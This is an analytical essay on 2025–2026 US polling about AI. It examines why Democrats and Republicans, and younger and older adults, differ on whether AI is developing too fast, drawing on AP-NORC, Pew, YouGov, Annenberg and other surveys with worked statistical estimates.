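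No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attached party or leader labels to AI policies in this way, so the size of the cue effect on AI is unknown.

One practical obstacle is that such an experiment needs many Republicans. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, the number required in each half is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 390

Here 0.84 is the multiplier for an 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is p × (1 − p) when opinion is evenly split. The experiment would need about 780 Republicans in total, and more to account for weighting. AP-NORC interviewed 669 Republicans in its unusually large September poll.

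Without an experiment, the evidence for party cues is only a correlation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compared support in Germany and the United States for four forms of AI moderation, including moderation for safety and to reduce bias. Supporters of the US Democratic Party and the German Green Party were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four. The paper interprets this as consistent with party cues because the pattern matches what those parties' leaders say. But people also choose parties that already match their views, and comparing party supporters can't distinguish that from the effect of cues.

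### Why do half of Republicans still say "too fast"?

The best clue comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's remarks in Ireland. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety in AI, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Republicans themselves chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%.

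So most Republicans either didn't know where Trump stood or thought he shared their own priority. Lenz's theory does not predict that people will adopt a position they don't know their leader holds. The 54% figure is less of a problem for the cue theory than it first appears, although it does mean Trump has had limited influence on this question so far.

It is not clear who commissioned the survey, because the one-page results sheet lists neither a sponsor nor a polling firm. Its layout and method description closely match two polls by advocacy groups, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). The same firm may have run all three, but that wouldn't identify the client. If the sponsor wants AI regulation, it had a reason to publish results that look bad for Trump, and it might not have published others. The questions are short and fairly neutral.

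The cue probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in the share of Republicans saying "too fast". As a rough calculation, suppose that only the 42% of Republicans who saw Trump as putting innovation first changed their views after the spring, and that 69% of all other Republicans still said "too fast". For the total to fall to 54%, the share among those who knew his position would have to drop by 36 points, to 33%. An effect that large is possible but seems unlikely. Part of the fall may also come from AP-NORC's wording, which asked about AI in the United States. Comparing Republicans who know Trump's position with those who don't would help test the cue's effect, but no pollster has published the two groups' answers on pace separately.

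Republicans also heard conflicting messages from their own side. Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, backed a slowdown, and some Republican state leaders wanted safeguards that the White House opposed. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly did not think having no regulation was best.

A Republican could also agree with Trump and still answer "too fast", because AP-NORC asked whether AI is developing too fast, while Trump argues that slowing down would help China. Someone could fear where AI is heading but oppose a slowdown because they fear losing to China more. Republicans can also worry about AI without objecting to its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but also that "the speed doesn't really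 bother me."

### How do voters rate Trump on AI?

If Republicans were taking their views on AI from Trump, most of them should at least approve of how he handles it. A majority does only when pollsters don't offer "not sure" as an answer.

In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. His overall job rating was nearly the same, with 31% approving and 69% disapproving. His approval ratings on immigration (39%) and the economy (26%) were further from his overall rating. Many people probably have no separate view of his AI policy and answered based on their general opinion of him.

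*Trump and AI* offered a "not sure" option when it asked about Trump's AI policy. Among Republicans, 42% chose that option, 40% approved of the policy and 18% disapproved. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, nearly twice the share that approved of his AI policy. Democrats were more decided, with 86% disapproving of his AI policy and 95% disapproving of his performance overall.

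AP-NORC hasn't published Trump's approval rating on AI by party, but we can estimate it roughly from the total. If about 5% of Democrats and 15% to 25% of independents approved, then 62% to 70% of Republicans must have. In *Trump and AI*, 69% of Republicans who had an opinion approved, so the two polls are compatible. The difference between 40% and two-thirds comes mostly from people who lean towards Trump when they have to choose.

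Other pollsters found similar ratings. In a September survey of 1,000 people, 57% said Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March (UMass Poll, *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of the other two answers.

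| Poll | When | Population | Approve or "well" | Disapprove or "poorly" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | Americans | 23% | 57% | 20% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | Likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Adults | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from EconoTimes | November | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% |

The accord of 29 September doesn't seem to have raised Trump's rating much. The UMass and Reuters/Ipsos figures from before and after it are nearly the same, although the pollsters surveyed different populations. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) also found that a majority disapproved of his handling of AI in a survey from 1 to 5 October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos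 poll in which most voters thought neither his administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

These ratings suggest that cues have influenced Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats readily extend their dislike of Trump to his AI policy, but many Republicans have not extended their support. If more Republicans learn his position and adopt it, their "too fast" share could fall further, widening the party gap. Those who learn his position and dislike it may stay unsure or disapprove of him on AI while still supporting him overall.

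### Trust in whoever governs

The change of president could also have affected views on AI even without party cues about AI. People who trust the government to catch problems have less reason to want slower progress than people who think nobody competent is in charge. If trust is the main cause, supporters of the party out of power should be warier of AI's pace, and opinion in both parties should shift when the presidency changes hands.

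Republicans now trust information from federal agencies more than Democrats do, a reversal from 2024. AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, a nonpartisan organization that publishes government data, surveyed 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August 2026. They found that 49% of Republicans had at least a moderate amount of trust in this information, up from 26% in 2024. Among Democrats, the share fell from 72% to 41%.

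Views on AI moved in the same direction but much less. The party gap in Pew's question about confidence in the government to regulate AI changed by 29 points between 2024 and February 2026, while the gap in its question about concern over AI in daily life changed by 14 points between 2023 and June 2025. A loss of general trust in government might well have a large effect on confidence in AI regulation and a smaller one on worry about AI itself.

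Trust in government can't explain the whole 22-point party gap on pace. Even if everyone who distrusts federal information said "too fast" and no one who trusts it did, an 8-point difference in trust would create a party gap of only 8 points. The margin of error for the difference in trust is about 10 points, so the true difference could be as large as 18, but the real effect of trust on views about pace must be far weaker than in this extreme case. Pew's question on regulating AI is closer to the subject, but the parties were only 13 points apart on it in February.

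The evidence from timing also rests on a single change of president. Pew took its 2021 to 2024 readings under Joe Biden and its later ones under Trump, so anything else that changed around January 2025 would fit the timing just as well. The next Democratic presidency will be a better test. If trust is the main cause, Republicans should become the warier party again, even if their leaders say little about AI.

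Some evidence comes from questions that mention the current government's plans. AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In one question, it described the federal government as already working with AI companies to test advanced models before release, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported this testing. In another, it asked people to choose between required and voluntary review of advanced models, without mentioning that work, and 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review.

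The party gap was −9 points on one question and +8 on the other. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so either could be due to chance. The 17-point difference between them is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. It suggests that Democrats become less supportive of oversight, and Republicans more supportive, when they picture Trump's administration doing it. But AIPI did not assign the wordings at random, and they differed in other ways. For example, the question about testing referred to national security. The result also fits the cue theory, because Republicans who read about the government's plans can infer that their own side supports those plans.

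### Do the parties worry about different things?

Democrats may say "too fast" more often because AI relates to problems they already care about, such as the environment. In a poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were at least very concerned. According to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans by 13 points, but this was the smallest party gap for any industry in the poll.

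The parties differ somewhat more on corporate power. In November 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted technology companies to give enough priority to AI safety, and 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted them. But the usual partisan divide over regulation was much smaller for AI. The parties were at least 34 points apart when the poll asked what worried people more about government regulation of business in general, and no more than 9 points apart on a similar question about AI.

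Both worries could contribute to the gap on pace, but the parties disagree about them less when it comes to AI than other industries. Older differences in outlook also can't explain the reversal on their own. Democrats have been more critical of big business and more concerned about the environment for decades, yet in 2023 Republicans were more likely to be worried about AI, and in 2024 the parties had equally little confidence in AI companies. Something must have made these worries matter more to Democrats' views of AI after that.

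One plausible explanation is the construction of data centers, which gives people a visible reason to connect AI with land, energy and electricity bills. In the UMass Poll, opponents of a local data center cited these concerns, along with distrust of AI and the industry. However, Republicans also opposed a data center in their own community, by 52% to 18%. Democrats were even less receptive, but worries about data centers are clearly common in both parties. Democrats may also have come to see AI companies as allies of Trump, which would make their distrust of the companies partly partisan.

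The party gap seems to reflect differences in how serious people think AI's risks are more than differences in which risks they recognize. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI, and concluded that the issue was still relatively nonpartisan. But in YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but their questions also set very different thresholds. Nearly everyone can agree that there is some risk, so asking only about that hides differences in how much people worry.

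Fear of extreme harm is also too common to be limited to one party. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Democrats and independents make up about 64% of adults, so many Republicans must share that concern.

The 24-point gap on seriousness is close to AP-NORC's 22-point gap on pace. If everyone who called the risks very serious also thought AI was developing too fast, the remaining "too fast" answers would come from almost the same share of each party, 23% of all Democrats and 25% of all Republicans. Those people would be about half of the Democrats and about a third of the Republicans who did not call the risks very serious. Under these assumptions, perceived seriousness would account for 12 to 16 of the 22 points. That is a maximum, because some people who see very serious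 risks surely don't say "too fast".

Even if this estimate is right, it doesn't explain why more Democrats think the risks are very serious. YouGov interviewed people from 18 to 21 September, days after Trump said that people were warning about things that wouldn't happen. Republicans may have followed his cue, had more trust in the government's ability to cope, or already had a better opinion of AI. In February, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI.

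### How much could gender and education explain?

Part of the party gap could come from demographic differences between the parties. If women worry more than men about AI, for instance, the party with more women will be more worried on average, even if party affiliation has no effect on people's views.

In AIPI's weighted sample, women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, a difference of 17 points. If women were 15 points more likely than men to say "too fast" within each party, this difference would add 0.17 × 15, or about 2.5 points, to the party gap. Even if every woman and no man said "too fast", it would add only 17 points, so gender can't explain the whole 22-point gap.

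Education explains even less of the party gap, because Democrats and Republicans have more similar levels of education. About 40% of Democrats in the same sample had a bachelor's or advanced degree, compared with 34% of Republicans. In EPIC's poll, 45% of college graduates were concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people without a high school degree. Even if graduates were 20 points more likely than everyone else to say "too fast", the difference in education would add only about 1 point to the party gap.

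Neither gender nor education is likely to explain the reversal between 2023 and 2026, because the share of women or graduates in each party doesn't change that quickly. Gender could be an exception if men's and women's views of AI moved far apart during those years.

Studies that control for these traits also find that party matters, but they use older data or different populations. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) analyzed 2022 and 2023 surveys of officials, controlling for age, education, gender and race. Democrats supported several AI policies more than Republicans did, and each of these differences was statistically significant. The study found no statistically significant differences by gender or education.

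When those officials answered, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters, so Democratic officials' greater support for regulation didn't depend on Democratic voters being more worried. It may reflect the parties' long-standing disagreement about regulation, which is separate from worry about the pace of AI.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) studied support for slowing AI development, which is closer to what the AP-NORC poll asked about. It used a 2023 survey of 1,099 people to examine whether trust in government, trust in AI companies and perceived risk predict that support, controlling for gender, education and political orientation. Repeating the analysis with 2026 data would show how much of the party gap remains among people with similar levels of trust and perceived risk.

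## Do other polls also find younger adults more worried about the pace?

Most other polls don't. In 2026, YouGov and Fox News found that older Americans were more likely than younger ones to say AI is moving too fast, and Pew found almost no difference between age groups. Only AP-NORC's September poll found younger adults more worried. If we allow for chance and for differences between the polls, the true age gap on pace is probably no more than about 5 points in either direction.

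Polls agree more about what people expect AI to do than about how they view its pace. In polls that recruit respondents at random, adults under 30 are usually the most likely to think AI will harm society and reduce the number of jobs, but they aren't consistently more likely than older adults to say it is moving too fast.

### The pace question

YouGov's May poll, which had no "don't know" option, contrasts most clearly with AP-NORC. In it, 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, 15 points lower than the 79% of those 65 and older. A third of the under-30s said the pace was about right, the highest share of any age group.

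YouGov's next poll, around 1 June, gives age figures only for the answer "about the right pace", which 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older adults chose. Older adults were therefore more likely to say "too quickly", unless they were about 10 points more likely to be undecided.

A January Fox News poll of registered voters also found that those 65 and older were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too quickly, but Fox's story gives no percentages. The sample of 1,005 voters might include 150 people under 30, and the margin of error for that group would be at least 8 points. White voters were also more likely than nonwhite voters to say "too quickly". Since older voters are more often white, part of the age difference may be due to race.

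Pew's February survey, the largest of these, found that 61% to 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). The paper gives the range but not each group's figure, so the age gap could be anywhere from −4 to +4 points.

In March, a Quinnipiac University poll asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, which measures surprise more than disapproval. Among both Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) and baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964), 54% said it was.

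### Expected harm and lost jobs

Younger adults stand out much more when pollsters ask about AI's effects than about its pace. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) reports a share of 37% for all adults 50 and older.

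The gap was wider in surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also uses a probability-based panel. The surveys asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In February and March, 53% of adults under 30 and 32% of those 65 and older expected a negative impact, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June and July, the shares were 47% and 30%.

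Annenberg interviewed only 222 people under 30 in the first wave and 213 in the second. Using Annenberg's published design effect of 1.67, the margin of error for each age gap is about 11 points, which is smaller than either gap (21 and 17 points). But the second wave does not independently confirm the first, because 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had taken part in both.

Quinnipiac's results are an exception. Similar shares of Generation Z (55%) and baby boomers (58%) said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. But Generation Z was more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities, at 81% compared with 66% of baby boomers.

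Two other surveys using probability-based panels also found younger adults more pessimistic about jobs. McClain and Park report that in June, 73% of adults under 30 and 63% of those 65 and older expected fewer jobs. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% and 50% of these groups expected a negative impact on employment. A May YouGov poll of 2,064 adults for CBS found the opposite pattern, with 57% of adults under 30 and 66% of those 65 and older expecting AI to decrease the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026).

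The table compares the youngest and oldest adults in each poll. Quinnipiac's groups are Generation Z and baby boomers, and AP-NORC's older group starts at 60 instead of 65. A positive age gap means that a larger share of the youngest group gave the answer.

| Poll | Answer counted | Population | Sample | Youngest | Oldest | Age gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Registered voters | Random, from voter file | – | – | Young higher |
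| Fox News, January 2026 | Use of AI moving too quickly | Registered voters | Random, from voter file | – | – | Old higher |
| Pew, February | Advancing too quickly | Adults | Probability-based panel | 61–65% | 61–65% | −4 to +4 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Moving too fast | Adult citizens | Opt-in panel | 64% | 79% | −15 |
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | Adults | Probability-based panel | 70% | 60% | +10 |
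| Pew, February | Negative impact on society | Adults | Probability-based panel | 48% | 35% | +13 |
| Annenberg, February–March | Negative impact on the US | Adults | Probability-based panel | 53% | 32% | +21 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Negative impact on the US | Adults | Probability-based panel | 47% | 30% | +17 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm than good in daily life | Adults | Random telephone numbers | 55% | 58% | −3 |
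| Quinnipiac, March | Fewer job opportunities | Adults | Random telephone numbers | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| CBS News, May | Fewer jobs | Adults | YouGov's opt-in panel | 57% | 66% | −9 |
| Pew, June | Fewer jobs | Adults | Probability-based panel | 73% | 63% | +10 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Negative impact on employment | Adults | Probability-based panel | 69% | 50% | +19 |

### Pace and harm are different judgments

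Pew's February survey is the best evidence that people judge the pace of AI separately from its effects. The age gap was 13 points on harm to society but no more than 4 points on pace. Because the same respondents answered both questions in the same week, neither timing nor the choice of panel can explain that difference.

Opinions about AI's pace and its effect on society are only loosely connected in these figures. At least 61% of adults 65 and older said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 35% expected it to be bad for society, so at least 26% objected to the speed without expecting a bad result. Among adults under 30, that share was at least 13%. Many older people seem to want AI to slow down even though they think it could turn out well or don't know how it will turn out.

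Pew's and Annenberg's findings on harm therefore can't confirm AP-NORC's age gap on pace. They make it more plausible that young adults are worried about AI, but a poll can find young adults much more pessimistic about the future than older adults and no more likely to say "too fast".

### Older adults are more often unsure

Some of the age gap on harm exists because older people are more often unsure. In Pew's survey, 21% of adults 65 and older were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of adults under 30. Excluding them, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a negative impact, which reduces the gap from 13 points to 8. The gap on AI's effect on people personally falls from 9 points to about 3. Annenberg's gaps barely change because fewer of its older respondents were unsure.

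Older adults' greater tendency to answer "not sure" could also hide an age gap on pace. Overall, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure about the pace of AI, and older adults were probably overrepresented among them. If 63% of both age groups said "too quickly", and 21% of older adults and 8% of younger adults were unsure, as on the question about society, then "too quickly" would have been the answer of about 80% of older adults and 68% of younger adults with an opinion. Those figures are close to what YouGov found in May without a "don't know" option, which was 79% of older adults and 64% of younger adults.

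Pew and YouGov may therefore disagree less than they appear to, but this makes AP-NORC's result harder to explain. Nearly everyone in its poll also chose one of the three answers on pace, so if older adults tend to say "too fast" when they have to choose, AP-NORC should also have found them more likely than younger adults to say it.

### How reliable are opt-in polls of young adults?

The 2026 polls on jobs suggest that opt-in polls can misjudge young adults. Younger adults were more pessimistic about jobs than older adults in all three surveys with random recruitment, but less pessimistic in the CBS News poll. CBS's age gap of −9 points is 28 points below Annenberg's +19, twice the margin of error of about 14 points on that difference. CBS and Annenberg worded their questions differently, but Quinnipiac's wording was close to CBS's and it found a gap of +15. Most of the disagreement is about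 young adults. CBS and Quinnipiac both found that 66% of their older group expected fewer jobs, but in the youngest group CBS found 57% and Quinnipiac found 81%.

Polls disagree on whether younger adults are more opposed to local data centers. Around 1 June, YouGov found that 50% of adults under 30 opposed building data centers in their community, compared with 62% of older adults. In Annenberg's summer wave, 70% of adults under 30 opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 57% to 60% of each older group. The polls differ by 20 points among adults under 30, but only by a few points among older adults.

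Some young respondents may have answered carelessly, but that can't explain the whole gap between the CBS and Pew surveys. If 73% of young adults really expect fewer jobs, as in Pew's survey, and careless respondents choose at random among CBS's three answers, 40% of the under-30s in the CBS sample would have to be careless to lower the figure to 57%. The young people who volunteer for online panels probably also like technology more than others their age. Weighting on age, education and past vote doesn't correct for that, and CBS News notes that its margin of error doesn't include this kind of selection bias.

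This problem explains the results on jobs better than the results on pace. On pace, YouGov and AP-NORC differ by 6 points among younger adults (64% in YouGov, 70% in AP-NORC) and by 19 points among older adults (79% and 60%), so YouGov's young volunteers are unlikely to be the main reason the two polls disagree. Fox, which used a random sample, also found older voters more worried in January. An opt-in panel may have exaggerated YouGov's age gap, but it is unlikely to have created all of it.

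A small part of the difference among older adults could come from the pollsters' different age cutoffs. In Pew's June survey, 59% of those 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 47% of those aged 50 to 64. If people aged 60 to 64 resemble the 50-to-64 group as a whole and make up a quarter of adults 60 and older, the share more concerned than excited would be about 3 points lower among adults 60 and older than among those 65 and older.

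### Did opinion change between May and September?

Young adults have become more worried about AI over the past two years, so a later poll should find them closer to older adults in their level of worry, or more worried. Pew's yearly question on AI in daily life shows this rise best. The figures are the shares who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and older | Age gap (points) |
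|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 43% | −12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 45% | −16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 61% | −19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 59% | −20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 56% | −9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 59% | −4 |

From 2024 to 2026, the age gap in worry shifted 16 points towards younger adults. Fox's polling supports this trend. Balara reports that the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 13 points in the two years to December 2025, nearly twice the rise among all voters.

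But this trend is too slow to explain why AP-NORC and YouGov disagree. At 8 points a year, the age gap would have moved about 3 points between early May and late September, but the two polls are 25 points apart. Annenberg's figures also show no sudden rise among the young. The share of them expecting a negative impact was 6 points lower in the summer than in the spring.

The September debate over slowing AI down could have caused a faster change, but most of that change would have to come from older adults becoming less worried. The share of Republicans saying "too fast" has fallen 15 points since early June, which could explain part of that, because older adults are more often Republican. But if Republicans are 15 percentage points more common among older adults than among younger ones, the fall would lower the older group's figure by only about 2 points relative to the younger group's.

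### Do voters differ from other adults?

Fox interviews only registered voters, and young people who register are not typical of their age group, which could have affected its January result. But Fox sampled the same population in December and found the opposite, with voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and older to favor a careful approach. YouGov also found older adults more worried in May, in a poll that included people who weren't registered. So polling only registered voters doesn't determine which age group appears more worried.

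The wording is a better explanation for Fox's reversal, because only the December question mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. Older voters could dislike the speed and still choose rapid development when the alternative seemed to be losing to China. AP-NORC's question focused on the United States, which may have had a similar but milder effect on some older respondents.

### How much of AP-NORC's gap is chance?

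AP-NORC's age gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so the true gap could be close to zero, which would be compatible with Pew's survey showing little or no age difference. If Pew interviewed about 600 people under 30 and 1,300 aged 65 and older, with the light weighting typical of its panel, its age gap has a margin of about 5 points. The difference between the two polls' age gaps then has a margin of about 10 points, roughly the size of the difference itself.

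Chance doesn't explain the difference between AP-NORC and YouGov as easily. An Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 people around 1 June had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which implies a design effect of about 2. If the May poll had the same design effect, and each of the two age groups made up a fifth of its sample, the margin on YouGov's gap of −15 points is about 10 points. That gap differs from AP-NORC's by 25 points, with a margin of about 13. Chance may explain part of the difference, but some of it must come from wording, sampling or a change of opinion.

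One way to combine the three polls is to give each gap a weight of one over the square of its margin, so that more precise polls count for more. If Pew's gap was zero, the average is

(0/5² + 10/9² − 15/10²) / (1/5² + 1/9² + 1/10²) ≈ −0.4 points

Pew's gap could be anywhere from −4 to +4, which would put the average between −3 and +2. The average would be nearly −5 if half of Pew's unsure respondents would have said "too quickly" when made to choose, and if older adults were as overrepresented among them as on the question about society. Adjusting the February and May polls to September would instead raise the basic average to about +3, if the age gap on pace has been moving as fast as Pew's gap on concern.

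These estimates rest on guessed group sizes, and averaging can't remove errors from how a pollster asks or whom it reaches. Still, they put AP-NORC's 10-point gap at the high end of what the evidence supports. Pew could narrow the range considerably by repeating its pace question and publishing the results by age group, since its large sample would easily detect a gap of 10 points.

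## Why might the age group that uses AI most be uneasy about its speed?

Adults under 30 are the most likely age group to use AI chatbots (two-thirds do), but also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Young adults are somewhat more Democratic than older ones, but that accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points in AP-NORC's age gap.

Many young adults fear that AI will reduce the number of jobs, but people aged 30 to 64 are just as likely to expect this. Young users stand out more when asked whether chatbots hurt their own creativity. Young adults' worry about AI in daily life has also risen steeply since 2024, while older adults' worry has changed little overall. Something in the past two years must therefore have affected the young in particular. The polls can't yet show whether their worry will fade with age.

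In most other polls, older adults are at least as worried about AI's pace as young adults are, so these explanations may show only why young adults are uneasy, not why they would be more uneasy than older people.

### How can people use AI and still want it to slow down?

The share of under-30s who use chatbots rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in February 2026, but Gottfried and colleagues note that young adults are no more favorable to AI than older adults. The table shows Pew's figures for four age groups. All are from the February survey except those on jobs, which McClain and Park report from June. The last row divides the row above it by the share who use chatbots.

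| Answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| AI will be negative for society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| AI will be negative for them personally | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| Chatbots hurt their own creativity | 20% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| The same, among users | 30% | 23% | 17% | 9% |

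People in their 30s and 40s use chatbots about as much as people under 30 do, and slightly more of them use one every day. Yet they are 9 percentage points less likely to expect AI to harm society, so heavier use alone can't explain why people under 30 are more pessimistic.

Many young people who use AI also worry about its speed. At least 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Only 34% of under-30s don't use chatbots, so even if all of them gave that answer, the remaining 27% of under-30s who gave it must be users. That means at least four in ten young users think AI is moving too quickly.

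Young people can find today's chatbots useful and still fear what comes next. They also trust AI for some tasks and not for others. The *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), run by the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard Kennedy School, surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 in November 2025. It found that 52% trusted AI for school and work tasks, but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support.

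A Gallup survey of Generation Z in 2025 found similarly mixed feelings. AI made 41% of them anxious and 36% excited.

Some people use AI because it is hard to avoid. In February 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 voters to describe in their own words how they used it. The firm's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a Democratic man aged 18 to 34 who complains that Google adds AI to every search and that he has "no option to not use it." Voters of all ages and both parties made this complaint.

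### Is the age gap a party gap in disguise?

Party differences between young and older adults are too small to explain AP-NORC's full 10-point age gap. Young adults are about 8 points more Democratic than older ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, which covers 5,511 adults surveyed between January and June 2026 and counts leaners with their party. With a 22-point gap between the parties, young adults would have to be about 45 points more Democratic (10 / 0.22), and as much less Republican, for party alone to produce the full age gap.

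| Age | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 54% | 38% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| 65+ | 46% | 45% | 9% |

Suppose that 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and about 61% of everyone else said "too fast" at every age. The first two figures are AP-NORC's, and the third is the estimate for independents derived earlier from its total. The expected shares saying "too fast" are then

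Ages 18–29: (0.54 × 76 + 0.38 × 54 + 0.07 × 61) / 0.99 ≈ 66.5%

Ages 65 and older: 0.46 × 76 + 0.45 × 54 + 0.09 × 61 ≈ 64.8%

Pew's shares for the youngest group add up to 99% because of rounding, and dividing by 0.99 corrects for this. The difference in party mix therefore creates an age gap of 1.7 points. AP-NORC's older group starts at 60, and people in their early 60s are probably more Republican than those over 65, so the estimate rises to about 2 points.

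Errors in Pew's party shares would change this estimate only slightly. If the true Democratic share of under-30s were 5 points higher and the Republican share 5 points lower, party mix would explain about 1 more point of the age gap. But if the true age gap is only 2 or 3 points, which is consistent with the other polls on the pace of AI, party mix could explain most of it.

Nearly all of the party difference between young and old is among women. Two-thirds of women under 30 are Democrats, compared with half of women 65 and older. Among men, the shares are 44% and 41%. On the same assumptions, these party differences would make young women about 3 points more likely than older women to say "too fast", and young men less than 1 point more likely than older men. Pew Research Center warns that its samples of young men and young women are small.

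Age explains even less of the party gap. If every Democrat were under 30 and every Republican were 60 or older, AP-NORC's 10-point age gap could produce a party gap of only 10 points, less than half the 22-point gap the poll found. The parties are actually much closer in age. An estimate combining Pew's party figures with the age shares in AP-NORC's July poll puts about 23% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans under 30, and about 31% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans at 60 or older. These differences would create a party gap of about half a point.

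### Are young Republicans closer to older Republicans or to young Democrats?

No pollster seems to have reported views on AI's pace by age within each party, so the polls published so far don't settle this question. The closest evidence is Harvard's November 2025 poll, which compared young Democrats with young Republicans but included nobody over 29.

The party gap among young people in that poll was wider on opportunities than on job prospects. Among young Democrats, 52% said AI would take away more opportunities for them than it would create, compared with 37% of young Republicans. Majorities of both groups said AI threatened their job prospects, at 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

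The next table uses AP-NORC's totals to estimate what gaps of this size would imply about views of AI's pace. The estimates assume that 70% of all under-30s and 54% of all Republicans said "too fast", and that each party has the age mix described above. They also assume that middle-aged Republicans fall halfway between young and old ones, and that young independents fall a third of the way from young Republicans to young Democrats. The first two rows use Harvard's gaps, and the third uses AP-NORC's gap for adults of all ages.

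| Party gap among under-30s | Young Democrats | Young Republicans | Republicans 60 and older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 73% | 66% | 45% |
| 15 points | 76% | 61% | 49% |
| 22 points | 79% | 57% | 51% |

Young Republicans are much closer to older Republicans if the young are as divided by party as everyone else, but much closer to young Democrats if the party gap among the young is only 7 points. They are equally close to both groups when the gap is about 14 points. One of Harvard's two questions shows a larger gap than that, and the other shows a smaller one.

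AP-NORC's 70% figure for adults under 30 may also be too high. If the true figure is 64%, the same as for all adults, the dividing line falls to about 9 points, and young Republicans are more likely to resemble older members of their party.

On the other hand, party loyalty may affect young adults' views less. According to Gallup figures published by the radio station WIBC, 56% of Generation Z adults called themselves independents in 2025, compared with 47% of millennials in 2012 and 40% of Generation X in 1992. People with weak ties to a party have less reason to adopt its leaders' views on AI, which would make the party gap smaller among the young. Harvard counts people who lean toward a party as independents, so its party gaps are probably wider than they would be under AP-NORC's definition of the parties.

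### Are they afraid for their first jobs?

In Harvard's November 2025 poll, 59% of young people called AI a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. But GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* reports that only 26% considered AI a major threat, while 33% considered it a minor threat and 23% saw none.

Asked about their opportunities more generally, 44% expected AI to take away more than it created, and 14% expected the opposite. College graduates were a little more pessimistic (49%) than people without a degree who were not in college (42%). That fits a fear about office jobs, although with groups of this size, the 7-point difference could be partly chance.

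*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that only 3% of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 said they had lost a job to AI, while 24% said they knew someone who had. These answers probably miss the harm most relevant to beginners, which is companies not hiring because of AI, since applicants rarely learn whether that was the reason.

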